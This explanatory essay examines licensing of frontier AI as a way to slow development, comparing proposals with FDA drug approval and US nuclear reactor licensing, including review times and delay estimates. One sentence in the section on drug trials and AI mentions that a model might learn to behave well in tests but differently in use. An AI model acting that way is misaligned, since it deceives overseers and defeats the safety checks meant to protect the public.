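# Licensing Frontier AI Development as a Way to Slow It

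## How a licence can slow AI development

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Under a licensing regime, a company would legally need a government body's permission to train or release such a model. Governments already license new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors in roughly this way, and since 2023 researchers, senators and the heads of some AI companies have proposed the same for AI. They usually argue that, for safety, someone outside the company should check a dangerous technology before it spreads. Licensing would often slow developers too, because they would have to gather proof and wait for a decision. By 2026, much of the debate over AI policy was about the speed of development.

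How much a licence slows things depends first on the point in a model's life at which the developer has to ask.

### Where a gate could stand

A developer first assembles data, a model design and a lot of computing power ("compute"). In pretraining, which can occupy a large data center for months, the model learns from a vast body of text and other material. Further training turns it into a usable assistant or agent. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model, known as checkpoints, and tests them for abilities and dangers. The company's staff then use the model internally, often for research on its successor. Finally, the company releases the model, either by selling access over the internet while keeping the model on its own machines, or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), after which nobody can recall it.

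A gate is a point in this sequence that a project may not pass without permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers gates before training a model, publishing its weights and selling access to it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) raise the possibility of also gating later modifications to a model, or running a large data center. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Lifland (2026) quotes this proposal and broadly supports it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

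The release gate is the more familiar kind, and most licensed industries have one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for licensing, doubts that it is enough for AI, because thieves may take a model before its release and developers use models internally and try them on paid testers well before then. A release gate also does little to slow research, at least until the lost revenue leaves a company short of money, because a company that is barred from selling a model can still have it write code and run experiments for the next one.

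If a company needs a licence before it trains a model, the regulator has to judge the company and its plans, because there is no model to test yet. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that a development licence could depend on security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

### What makes a rule a licence

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, both at Harvard, give the most exact definition of the strong form of licensing, which they call approval regulation and model on American drug regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it carries out some further activity, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The regulator needs the data to make that decision, and its power to refuse gives firms a reason to test thoroughly and in the way it prescribes.

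A moratorium stops every developer for a period, whatever the merits of any single project, whereas a licence stops each project until that project passes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a simple moratorium in *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026, in which companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none for training. Even a developer with an excellent safety record would have to wait. The difference matters politically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but also asks for slower development and a government power to block models. However, a licence would amount to a moratorium if no developer could meet its standard of proof.

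Weaker rules leave the decision with the developer. A registration rule requires it to enter itself or its model on an official list, and a notice rule requires it to tell the government what it is about to do. If officials may refuse the registration, and the activity is illegal without it, the registration is a licence, whatever it is called. Governments can also require testing without having a veto. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report certain test results, as Carpenter and Ezell note, but no approval depended on the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators with deep access to non-public information assess a company's practices and check its safety claims. These audits would produce findings, but someone else would have to use them to grant or refuse permission.

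Current American law is at this weaker end. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, California's and New York's frontier AI laws require developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophe. Illinois also requires evaluation by third parties. The federal executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement, although the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's later conduct amounted to one.

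A licence is also only one way to slow AI on purpose. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of measure: safety gates, which include licences, limits on inputs such as compute, and speed limits on progress itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes an input limit that would cap research on new capabilities at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. The cap would not require anyone to judge whether a particular model was safe. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that it would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI would rapidly improve itself, by one year.

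### The choices inside a licence

Two regimes with the same name can have very different effects on pace, so it is worth setting out the choices that separate them.

The first question is which models need a licence. Many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers such thresholds useful but unlikely to work as a complete solution. One reason, given by Carpenter and Ezell, is that people further down the supply chain can retrain a model, or build software around it, in ways that change its risks. Lawmakers then have to decide whether the result is a new model that needs a new licence. If every modification counts, developers will need new licences often.

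When the evidence is inconclusive, a project is stopped if the developer bears the burden of proof and goes ahead if the regulator does. The standard of proof, which is set separately, determines how strong the evidence must be. Drug regulators often know which harms to look for and can estimate how frequent they are. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this is true of frontier AI, where some harms may have no calculable probability and others may not have occurred to anyone. If they are right, the evidence could usually be inconclusive, and the burden of proof would decide a large share of applications.

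A licence's effect on speed also depends on the default rule, which determines what happens if the regulator does not answer in time. This rule matters most when review capacity, the number of applications the regulator can properly assess in a given period, is low. An understaffed office slows the whole industry if projects must wait for an answer, but slows nobody if they may proceed without one. Amodei's wording is ambiguous on this point. A power to block models that "present an unacceptable risk" would leave a project lawful until the government acted, but according to The Decoder, in June 2026 Amodei used aircraft certification as a model, and an aircraft has to pass inspection before it ships.

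Licensing rules can also include exemptions and appeals. Amodei has said that many of the rules Anthropic has favored exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs (Fortune, 2026). *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would let an auditor clear one named checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when a harmful model is already doing damage and the new one could counter it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* counts the procedural safeguards of approval regulation as a legal strength because they give developers a way to pursue grievances. These safeguards can also lengthen disputes. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and the AI Futures Project warns that case-by-case judgment lets a government punish a company it dislikes.

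### A worked illustration

Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 12 months. If a law then requires an approval that takes 3 months, and the next step cannot begin until the approval arrives, each cycle takes 15 months. The developer's pace falls by 20%, so it produces four generations in five years instead of five.

If a development cycle takes *T* months and waiting for approval lengthens it by *d* months, the pace falls by *d*/(*T* + *d*). The added delay *d* may be much smaller than the official review time, because the developer can use the review period for work it had to do anyway, such as preparing data for the next run. For example, if a three-month review follows a 12-month cycle and the developer spends two of the three months on such work, the cycle grows to 13 months and the pace falls by about 8%. If all three months overlap with other necessary work,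 the pace does not fall.

If AI-assisted research shortened the natural cycle to 3 months, the same review would halve the pace. A fixed delay therefore slows development by a larger proportion when progress is faster, provided that the delay still blocks the next step.

The number of model generations is a poor measure of capability, because researchers keep finding better methods while a training run is delayed, and the run can use all of them when it starts. annawang calls this an algorithmic overhang, and partly for that reason proposes a waiting period in which developers can't use a new checkpoint internally but can continue training.

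Forecasters have estimated the size of these effects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's model this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which is probably a slight underestimate, since the company's other research goes on. In the same model, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use each new model for AI research delays the full automation of that research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would carry on with the best model already in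 use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This explanation is more convincing than the exact figures, because both analyses rely on the same group's forecasting model and their agreement is therefore weak evidence.

A delay can also matter a great deal to one company while barely slowing the field. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone may lose its place, but a licence makes its domestic rivals wait too. That is much of a licence's appeal to companies that say they would like to slow down but cannot do so alone.

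### Intended delay, by-product delay and projects never started

Some of the delay is deliberate. annawang's proposal sets a minimum safety-testing period, 10 days at first and perhaps 90 later, which the developer must wait out even if it finishes its tests early.

Other delay is a by-product of the regulator's demand for proof, which takes time to produce. Most of that time may pass outside the regulator's office. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main burden of gatekeeping comes from the experiments that precede the agency's decision. They expect firms to run more experiments than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard for launching a product is likely to be higher than the firm's own. A firm with many future products also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, since a good reputation can shorten its later reviews.

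The delay that is hardest to measure comes from projects that developers never start because they fear refusal. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would earn $1.5 billion if released. With a release gate, the developer spends the $1 billion before it learns whether it can release the model, so training is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is above two thirds. With a training gate, a refusal comes before most of the money is spent, so applying may be worthwhile even with a lower chance of approval. A regulator that has never refused an application may still have slowed its industry considerably, and its statistics would not show the abandoned projects.

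People disagree about whether delay is bad when it is only a by-product of licensing. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that badly designed regulation will very often just slow AI unintentionally, and that the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with those of too little. On that view, even a month spent waiting for a licence does some good. A person waiting for a cure that AI might help to find would consider the same month a loss. Amodei is sympathetic to this concern, and recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

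### Who wants the delay

Amodei nevertheless concludes in that essay that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, similarly argues that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that society may need "the option to buy time". Leicht adds that slower progress would help institutions and cyberdefenders even without strict safety rules.

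Opponents fear bureaucracy and foreign competition. Fortune reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying that a central approval agency would put "sand in the gears". Competition from China also limits what a purely American licence could achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The group thinks that year leaves room for a temporary slowdown, but a licence that delayed American development by more than a year would give China the lead.

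Some of the people who most want a slowdown distrust licensing as a way to achieve it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making progress depend on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a dangerously capable model and that the pressure to continue is strong, so reviewers would probably approve dangerous models and give them official endorsement. Even an accurate reviewer might act too late. Westover would rather restrict the compute that companies use for AI research, or bar them from using recent models for it. Lifland shares much of this pessimism about risk assessment but still wants the government to have the power to refuse approval, arguing that companies would do a worse job of weighing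 the public's interest.

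## Drug approval in the United States

People who propose a licence for AI often model it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which new medicines Americans may buy. Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for such a system in October 2026. Three months earlier, the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had said that the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Drug approval is also a good source of evidence on delay, because economists have tried for more than fifty years to measure how much it slows the industry.

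### Two gates with opposite defaults

A company with a promising molecule first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA an "investigational new drug" application with the test results and the planned trial. Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold" or gives permission sooner. The company can therefore start the trial without a reply from the FDA, but it does need approval from an ethics board.

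The trials usually come in three phases. Phase I looks for basic toxicity, typically in healthy volunteers, and phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a second application for permission to sell the drug, with a huge dossier of trial and manufacturing data. Unlike with the first application, the company can't go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond. Nobody may sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long the review takes.

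The first gate can have the more permissive default because a trial exposes relatively few people, under supervision, and the FDA can still stop it. The company must report a serious and unexpected suspected side effect within 15 days, or within 7 if it is fatal or life-threatening. A hold takes effect at once. Commenters on a draft of the rules asked for a chance to object first, and the FDA replied in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its reviewers had little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. The company may change the design of a running trial without another 30-day wait, once it has sent the change to the FDA and the ethics board has approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts this two-gate structure to AI.

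Trials can be slow to start even under a permissive default. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), agency official Karim Mikhail complains that companies routinely submit more data than the agency needs because they fear a hold. Mikhail also says that phase I trials can take up to two years in the United States and take nine months in China. The comparison is part of an argument for reform and sets an upper limit for the United States against what looks like a typical time for China, and Mikhail blames part of the American delay on ethics reviews, hospital contracts and recruitment. Still, the complaint about excess data fits Carpenter and Ezell's claim that the main burden of gatekeeping falls before the regulator's decision. In September, the FDA (2026) described a pilot program for the same stage, in which outside research institutions will help companies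 prepare their first applications.

### How the default changed in 1962

Companies in the United States could once sell new drugs by default. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the FDA's history of the law, *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, manufacturers now had to prove a drug safe before selling it. The government could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or if it had too little information to judge.

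An application took effect automatically on the 60th day after filing unless officials intervened. They could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day while they investigated. So although the company bore the burden of proof, a weak application could succeed if nobody objected in time.

Drug approval then depended heavily on the individual reviewer, as the case of the sedative thalidomide showed. The FDA's Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. Abroad, thalidomide caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns. This near miss compelled Congress to pass a stricter law, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

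The *Drug Amendments of 1962* barred companies from selling a new drug until officials approved it. Officials had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. The company then had 30 days to request the hearing, which had to begin within another 90 days, and officials had to decide within 90 days of the due date for final briefs. A disputed application could therefore take 390 days, plus the time for the hearing and the briefs. Nothing in the amendments allowed a company to start selling if officials missed a deadline.

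Congress also raised the standard of proof and widened what companies had to prove. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which the law defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. Officials could withdraw an approval if new evidence undermined it, and suspend one immediately if the drug was an imminent hazard. The amendments also let officials demand animal test results before any human trial, which laid the basis for a review before human testing.

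A company could therefore learn from the statute what kind of evidence it needed and on what grounds the government might refuse approval. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the US government's vetting of AI models in 2026 has no such standard, so nobody knows what would make a model safe enough to release.

### How much the amendments slowed new drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious study of how the amendments affected consumers. Companies had introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs built on a single chemical that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of about 62%. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more from useful drugs never arriving than they saved on drugs that did not work. Overall, Peltzman estimated, the amendments hurt consumers about as much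 as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending.

The conclusion was disputed from the start. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the *Journal of Political Economy*, also titled *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. According to a 1977 essay hosted by the Cato Institute, policy experts gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly" reception. The essay argues that there is no obvious way to settle whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily, because the answer depends on uncertain risks and on values that differ between people.

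One weakness of comparing a country before and after a law is that other things changed as well. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing, and chemists may have used up the easier discoveries. A simple count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a cure.

The timing counts against the idea that discoveries were gradually running out, because introductions of new drugs rose before the amendments and then fell suddenly. In the three four-year periods before the amendments, companies introduced about 39, 42 and 44 new chemical entities a year. In the next two periods, they introduced 17 and 15 a year.

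Economists later tried to isolate the amendments' effect by comparing the United States with Britain, where drug companies faced the same state of science under different rules. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries but fell further in the United States. That suggests the amendments caused a substantial part of the American decline, though not all of it.

Patients and doctors noticed a "drug lag", in which medicines reached Americans later than Europeans or not at all. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain for the years 1962 to 1971 and found nearly four times as many new drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States. Some American companies began to launch drugs abroad first. They could not export unapproved drugs from the United States, so they had to build factories in other countries too.

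*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA does more harm than good. It draws on comparisons over time, between countries, and between FDA-reviewed uses of a drug and "off-label" uses, for which doctors may prescribe an approved drug without further permission. The off-label comparison bears mainly on whether patients need the FDA to check effectiveness. It is less informative about safety review, because a drug prescribed off-label has already passed that review.

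Most of the added time probably arose before the FDA's review began. Reviews took about seven months on average in the 1950s. According to a Cato Institute history of drug approval, development had lengthened from a couple of years to most of a decade by 1976, and the estimated cost of a new drug had reached $24 million, 10 to 20 times the figure for the early 1960s. The amendments cannot explain all of these increases, because scientists' own standards for trials were also rising.

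These numbers show that a licence can cut the flow of new products by a large fraction without banning anything, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect for AI. The 1962 law required proof that a drug worked, in addition to the proof of safety already required, whereas most AI proposals would cover only safety. Peltzman also counted every useful drug that failed to appear as a loss, while people who think AI is advancing too fast would count some missing models as a gain.

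The drug lag also raised fears that research would move to countries with weaker rules. Europe had long accepted less costly trials, summaries in place of full data, and easier standards for approval, but Carpenter and Ezell note that it moved toward the American system over time and that many observers now consider the European system the stricter of the two. Drug companies want access to both markets, which gives each regulator some leverage over foreign firms. An AI developer that wanted a model mainly for its own research would have less reason to care about access to a foreign market.

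### Paying for faster reviews

By the end of the 1980s the FDA was short of reviewers and companies were waiting years for decisions. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge them fees to pay for more staff, and in return the agency accepted target times for its reviews. KFF Health News, in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, repeats figures from the Wall Street Journal: the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, and on priority drugs within six. (An average can exceed the target because the first decision may be a request for more evidence, after which the company has to apply again.)

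This is again a comparison over time, so the fees may not account for all of the speedup. Even so, it is reasonable evidence that limited review capacity had been delaying approvals, since extra staff would do little to speed up decisions held up by unresolved scientific questions.

Total drug development time fell by a smaller proportion. If the work before an application takes eight years, cutting the review from 33 months to 19 reduces the total from 129 months to 115, or about 11%. For an AI developer with a cycle of a few months, the same cut would reduce the total by a far larger proportion.

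Faster decisions may also be worse. Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of the paper on an FDA for AI, studied this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, according to KFF Health News.

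Reviewers who were running out of time may have approved drugs they would otherwise have examined further. Alternatively, difficult drugs may take longer to review, so that risky cases collect near the deadline even if nobody hurries. The study cannot fully rule this out because drugs were not randomly assigned to early or late decisions. The first explanation is still plausible, because the pressure shifted decisions toward the FDA's targets even though no law forced the agency to meet them.

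A drug regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by holding back a good one. Extra reviewers can reduce both errors. A deadline without extra reviewers mostly reduces one error by increasing the other, and an AI regulator that Congress told to hurry would face the same tradeoff.

### Can the system work for AI?

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) presents drug regulation mainly as a way to produce knowledge. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The report suggests that approval could do the same for AI systems, which are opaque. It also contrasts a drug company, which loses the whole market for its product if it fails to satisfy the regulator, with a large technology company, which can treat a fine as a routine expense.

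In a January 2022 poll, 52% of respondents favored a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. AI Now includes the poll in a separate chapter, *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, which collects arguments on both sides.

In a discussion of *Lessons from the FDA for AI* on the forum LessWrong, commenters objected that the report leaves out the FDA's drawbacks. One called the agency a major failure that had done enormous harm to innovation and found it strange that the report didn't discuss this. Another replied that the report was about preventing harm to the people a technology affects. That describes the report fairly, but anyone who wants to copy the agency still needs to know its drawbacks.

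A harder problem is that companies may not be able to produce the necessary evidence. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable, and frontier AI lacks many of them.

A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same thing. Developers and users can easily modify an AI model, so test results for one version may not apply to the next. When an accident report shows that one version caused harm, the regulator also needs to know which other versions share the fault. A newly trained model could also be nearly identical to an approved one, in which case a full second review might reveal nothing new.

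A drug trial can reduce uncertainty about harm in a predictable way. If a side effect strikes 1 patient in 1,000 at random, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance of producing at least one case. This calculation can't be done for a catastrophe that might occur only once. Carpenter and Ezell compare "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators run on financial institutions. Such tests cover only the dangers someone has thought of, and those run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn during training to behave well in tests but differently in use.

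A drug that fails its trials can be shelved without harming anyone, but an unreleased model is still worth stealing or imitating. The harm from a single AI system could reach people who never chose to use it, including people in other countries. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicine, because one country's approval process would offer little protection from a model built elsewhere.

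These objections do not lead them to reject approval regulation. They treat the missing conditions as things that governments and the industry might create. A workable version would need, at the least:

- a clear rule for which models and modifications count as new;
- tests that measure dangerous abilities in a standard way, and a system for reporting incidents;
- regulators who can see inside the developer's testing, with enough staff to check it;
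- a way to detect unreported development, perhaps by tracking the large data centers that training requires;
- similar minimum rules in other countries.

Licensing would be easier if only a few large companies could afford to build frontier models, since a regulator can watch a few companies more easily than hundreds. But having so few developers raises concerns about competition, especially since there is evidence that early applicants have an advantage in drug review.

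Staffing and access are likely to be problems even with a clear law. A study cited by Carpenter and Ezell found that five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised, even though they were dealing with an established regulator whose goodwill they needed. Carpenter and Ezell also note that US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that AI developers face no comparable scrutiny.

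Carpenter and Ezell would build the missing conditions gradually, learning from lighter rules such as registration and reporting. The FDA developed this way. Under a 1906 law, the government could remove most dangerous medicines only after they had gone on sale. Manufacturers had to prove safety under a 1938 law and effectiveness under a 1962 law. Both laws followed disasters or near disasters, as well as decades of progress in pharmacology and statistics.

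In *Safe Before Sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2023) favor a more immediate approach. They want developers of general-purpose models to bear the burden of proof, and regulators to monitor each model throughout its life and require approval at certain points. They argue against waiting because the possible harm is so severe. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms could come before a regulator has learned how to prevent them, and that society might not recover. But starting early would not give the regulator the tests it needs. Without them, a regulator that had to apply something like the 1962 standard could only refuse every application or approve models it did not understand.

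## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

American nuclear regulators also had to work without the tests they wanted. In the late 1960s they were approving reactors several times larger than any that had run, and nobody had tried out the emergency systems at that scale. Their licensing system is the closest existing model for a training gate, because a power company needs permission before it builds a plant as well as before it runs one. (Reactors that the military or the Energy Department authorizes for itself fall outside the system.)

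### Two permissions for one plant

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed reactors until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the procedure of the time. A company applied for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and information for an antitrust check. Agency staff usually asked several hundred questions, then wrote a safety evaluation, which went to an independent committee of 15 experts. The staff also considered whether the region needed the power and whether the company could afford to finish the plant. Finally, a three-member board held public hearings, where opponents could contest the application, and then granted or refused the permit.

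By then engineers had designed only 30 to 35% of the reactor. They designed the rest during construction, and the agency approved it as they went. When the plant was nearly complete, the company submitted a final safety analysis and applied for an operating licence, which it needed to load fuel.

A regulator may find it hard to refuse a license at the second gate because companies argue that refusal would waste the money they have already spent. Ehrlich notes that regulators had deferred to such sunk costs even when the company had spent the money at its own risk. An AI regulator with only a release gate would face the same argument from a company that had just paid for a training run.

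In the 1980s the NRC began to develop a one-step alternative, now called a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The applicant must submit an "essentially complete design" at the start, with the most detail on the parts that matter most to safety. Companies can also get a standard design or a site approved in advance. The older two-step procedure seems to suit AI better, because a developer can't describe a finished model before training it.

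The legal test is whether there is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, which does not require proof that an accident is impossible. For decades regulators could not say how likely an accident was, so they required layers of backup equipment against the accidents they considered credible. A 1975 study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the probabilities and found the risk very small. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's own history of reactor regulation, a later tabulation showed that the true risk of a core melting could be ten times higher or lower than the estimates. As late as 1997, the commission required an extra spray system in a new design, even though risk calculations indicated the design was safe enough without it.

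Because "adequate" has no fixed meaning, regulators could demand more without a new law. After a technician's candle started a seven-hour fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC tightened its fire rules, which cost about $1 million per reactor. It could also order changes to plants it had already approved if the changes brought "substantial additional protection".

The applicant pays for the review by the hour, so a long series of questions adds to the company's fees as well as to the delay.

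### How reviews grew longer

Ehrlich gives the average time from application to construction permit, grouped by the year in which the agency issued the permit:

| Year | Construction permits issued | Average review (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 5 | 7 |
| 1968 | 23 | 14 |
| 1970 | 14 | 20 |
| 1971 | 4 | 21 |
| 1972 | 14 | 35 |
| 1974 | 9 | 31 |
| 1976 | 9 | 25 |
| 1977 | 11 | 39 |

The first increase came from a boom in orders. General Electric and Westinghouse had begun selling complete plants at fixed prices, at a heavy loss, to create a market. Power companies bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. From 1965 to 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%, so each employee had almost five times as much work.

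The work was also harder because companies now wanted to build plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while operating experience was limited to plants of 200 megawatts or less. Some of the delay came from poor organization at both the companies and the AEC. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that companies sent in incomplete applications and that the AEC had no formal training program or written instructions for its reviewers.

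In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained a small simulated reactor core through a break and injected emergency cooling water. About 90% of the water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The result raised doubts about reactor safety but was far from conclusive, because the model was only 9 inches long and differed from a real reactor in many ways. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was under pressure to speed up licensing, tried to keep the tests quiet and quickly issued interim rules. News of the tests got out anyway, and the AEC held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half. Critics had long complained that the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split it in two.

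The sharpest slowdown followed a court decision on environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC feared that this would delay licences, so it decided to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental questions at hearings only if someone raised them. On July 23, 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that this approach made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to weigh the full environmental impact of each plant against the alternatives, including for many plants that had already gone through licensing decisions.

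At the start of 1972, 65 applications covering 97 reactors were pending. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, attributes a 17-month halt in major licensing actions, which ended in May 1972, to the ruling and its aftermath. But the halt must have begun around the start of 1971, half a year before the ruling, so the ruling can explain only the later part. The overloaded staff and the dispute over emergency cooling probably contributed to the rest. The lasting effect was smaller than the industry had feared. The AEC and engineering firms had expected environmental reviews to add two years to each project, but by 1973 the reviews for new construction permits averaged less than 10 months.

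The Three Mile Island accident caused another halt. On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open, operators misread the problem, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The NRC stopped granting operating licences. It allowed fuel loading and low-power testing again 11 months later, and issued the next full-power licence 17 months after the accident. Over the following nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors, so the pause ended few projects.

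The new rules had longer-lasting effects. The NRC demanded better operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, and required a plan to evacuate everyone within 10 miles. The evacuation rule gave nearby states a way to block a finished plant. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, whose owner eventually agreed not to operate it. Massachusetts tried to block Seabrook the same way, just over its border in New Hampshire, but in 1988 the NRC decided it could accept a plan written by the utility. Seabrook's owners had applied for a construction permit in 1973 and got their operating licence in 1990. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a much smaller plant in Massachusetts, completed the same steps between 1956 and 1960.

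### A modern review: NuScale

NuScale Power applied in December 2016 for certification of a small 50-megawatt reactor, according to SNEPC's *NRC Moves to Issue Final Design Certification for NuScale Nuclear Module*. The NRC staff published their final safety report in August 2020, meeting the 42-month schedule that began when they accepted the application in early 2017.

The certification still had to become a federal regulation. In July 2022 the commissioners told the staff to issue it, and the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) took effect on February 21, 2023. The whole process took 74 months, 30 of them after the final safety report.

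By 2020 NuScale had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labor, equal to about 1,000 people working for a year, on compiling the information for its application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. These totals overstate what licensing required, because they include some engineering that any careful company would have done without a regulator. They are still consistent with Carpenter and Ezell's claim that preparing the evidence is the larger burden.

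The certificate also did not give anyone permission to build. A customer still needed a licence for a particular site, and the first customers, a group of utilities in the western United States, canceled their project in November 2023 after its expected costs rose. The review of NuScale's second design went more smoothly, and the NRC approved it in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule.

### Did licensing stop America from building reactors?

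Power companies ordered 38 reactors in 1972, 37 in 1973 and 33 in 1974, but only four in 1975 and three in 1976. After 1978, the NRC received no new construction permit applications for decades. Longer reviews, new safety rules, weak demand and expensive credit came within a few years of one another, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

Montgomery and Quirk (1978) make a case against regulation in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*. They find that costs rose before 1970 mostly because factories, builders and regulators could not keep up with orders, and after 1970 mainly because of new requirements that opponents had won through the licensing process, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. The average cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from $240 for plants that entered service in 1973 to $560 for those that entered service in 1976, far faster than inflation.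 Montgomery and Quirk thought the data too poor for a statistical test, so their ranking of the causes is an informed judgment based on the industry's history.

Ehrlich examined delays instead of costs and came to a different view. In a sample of 84 reactors under construction, the average project was 26 months behind schedule. Companies reconsidering whether they needed the power caused 27% of the delay, trouble raising money caused 19%, and problems managing construction caused 18%. Suppliers also delivered parts late or in poor condition, and at one plant Westinghouse had to redesign part of the containment system. Government bodies together caused another 19%, but the NRC caused at most about two months of delay per reactor. The NRC caused longer delays before construction, when 24 projects waited an average of 10 months beyond its 21-month target. Overall, Ehrlich concluded that licensing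 reform could not have prevented about two thirds of the delay.

This method probably understates the effect of regulation. Ehrlich counted construction delay from the date each company had set for itself. A company that expected strict rules would have allowed for them when it chose the date, so the extra time would not have counted as delay. The figures are therefore better evidence of the delay from regulation that companies did not expect than of the total delay it caused.

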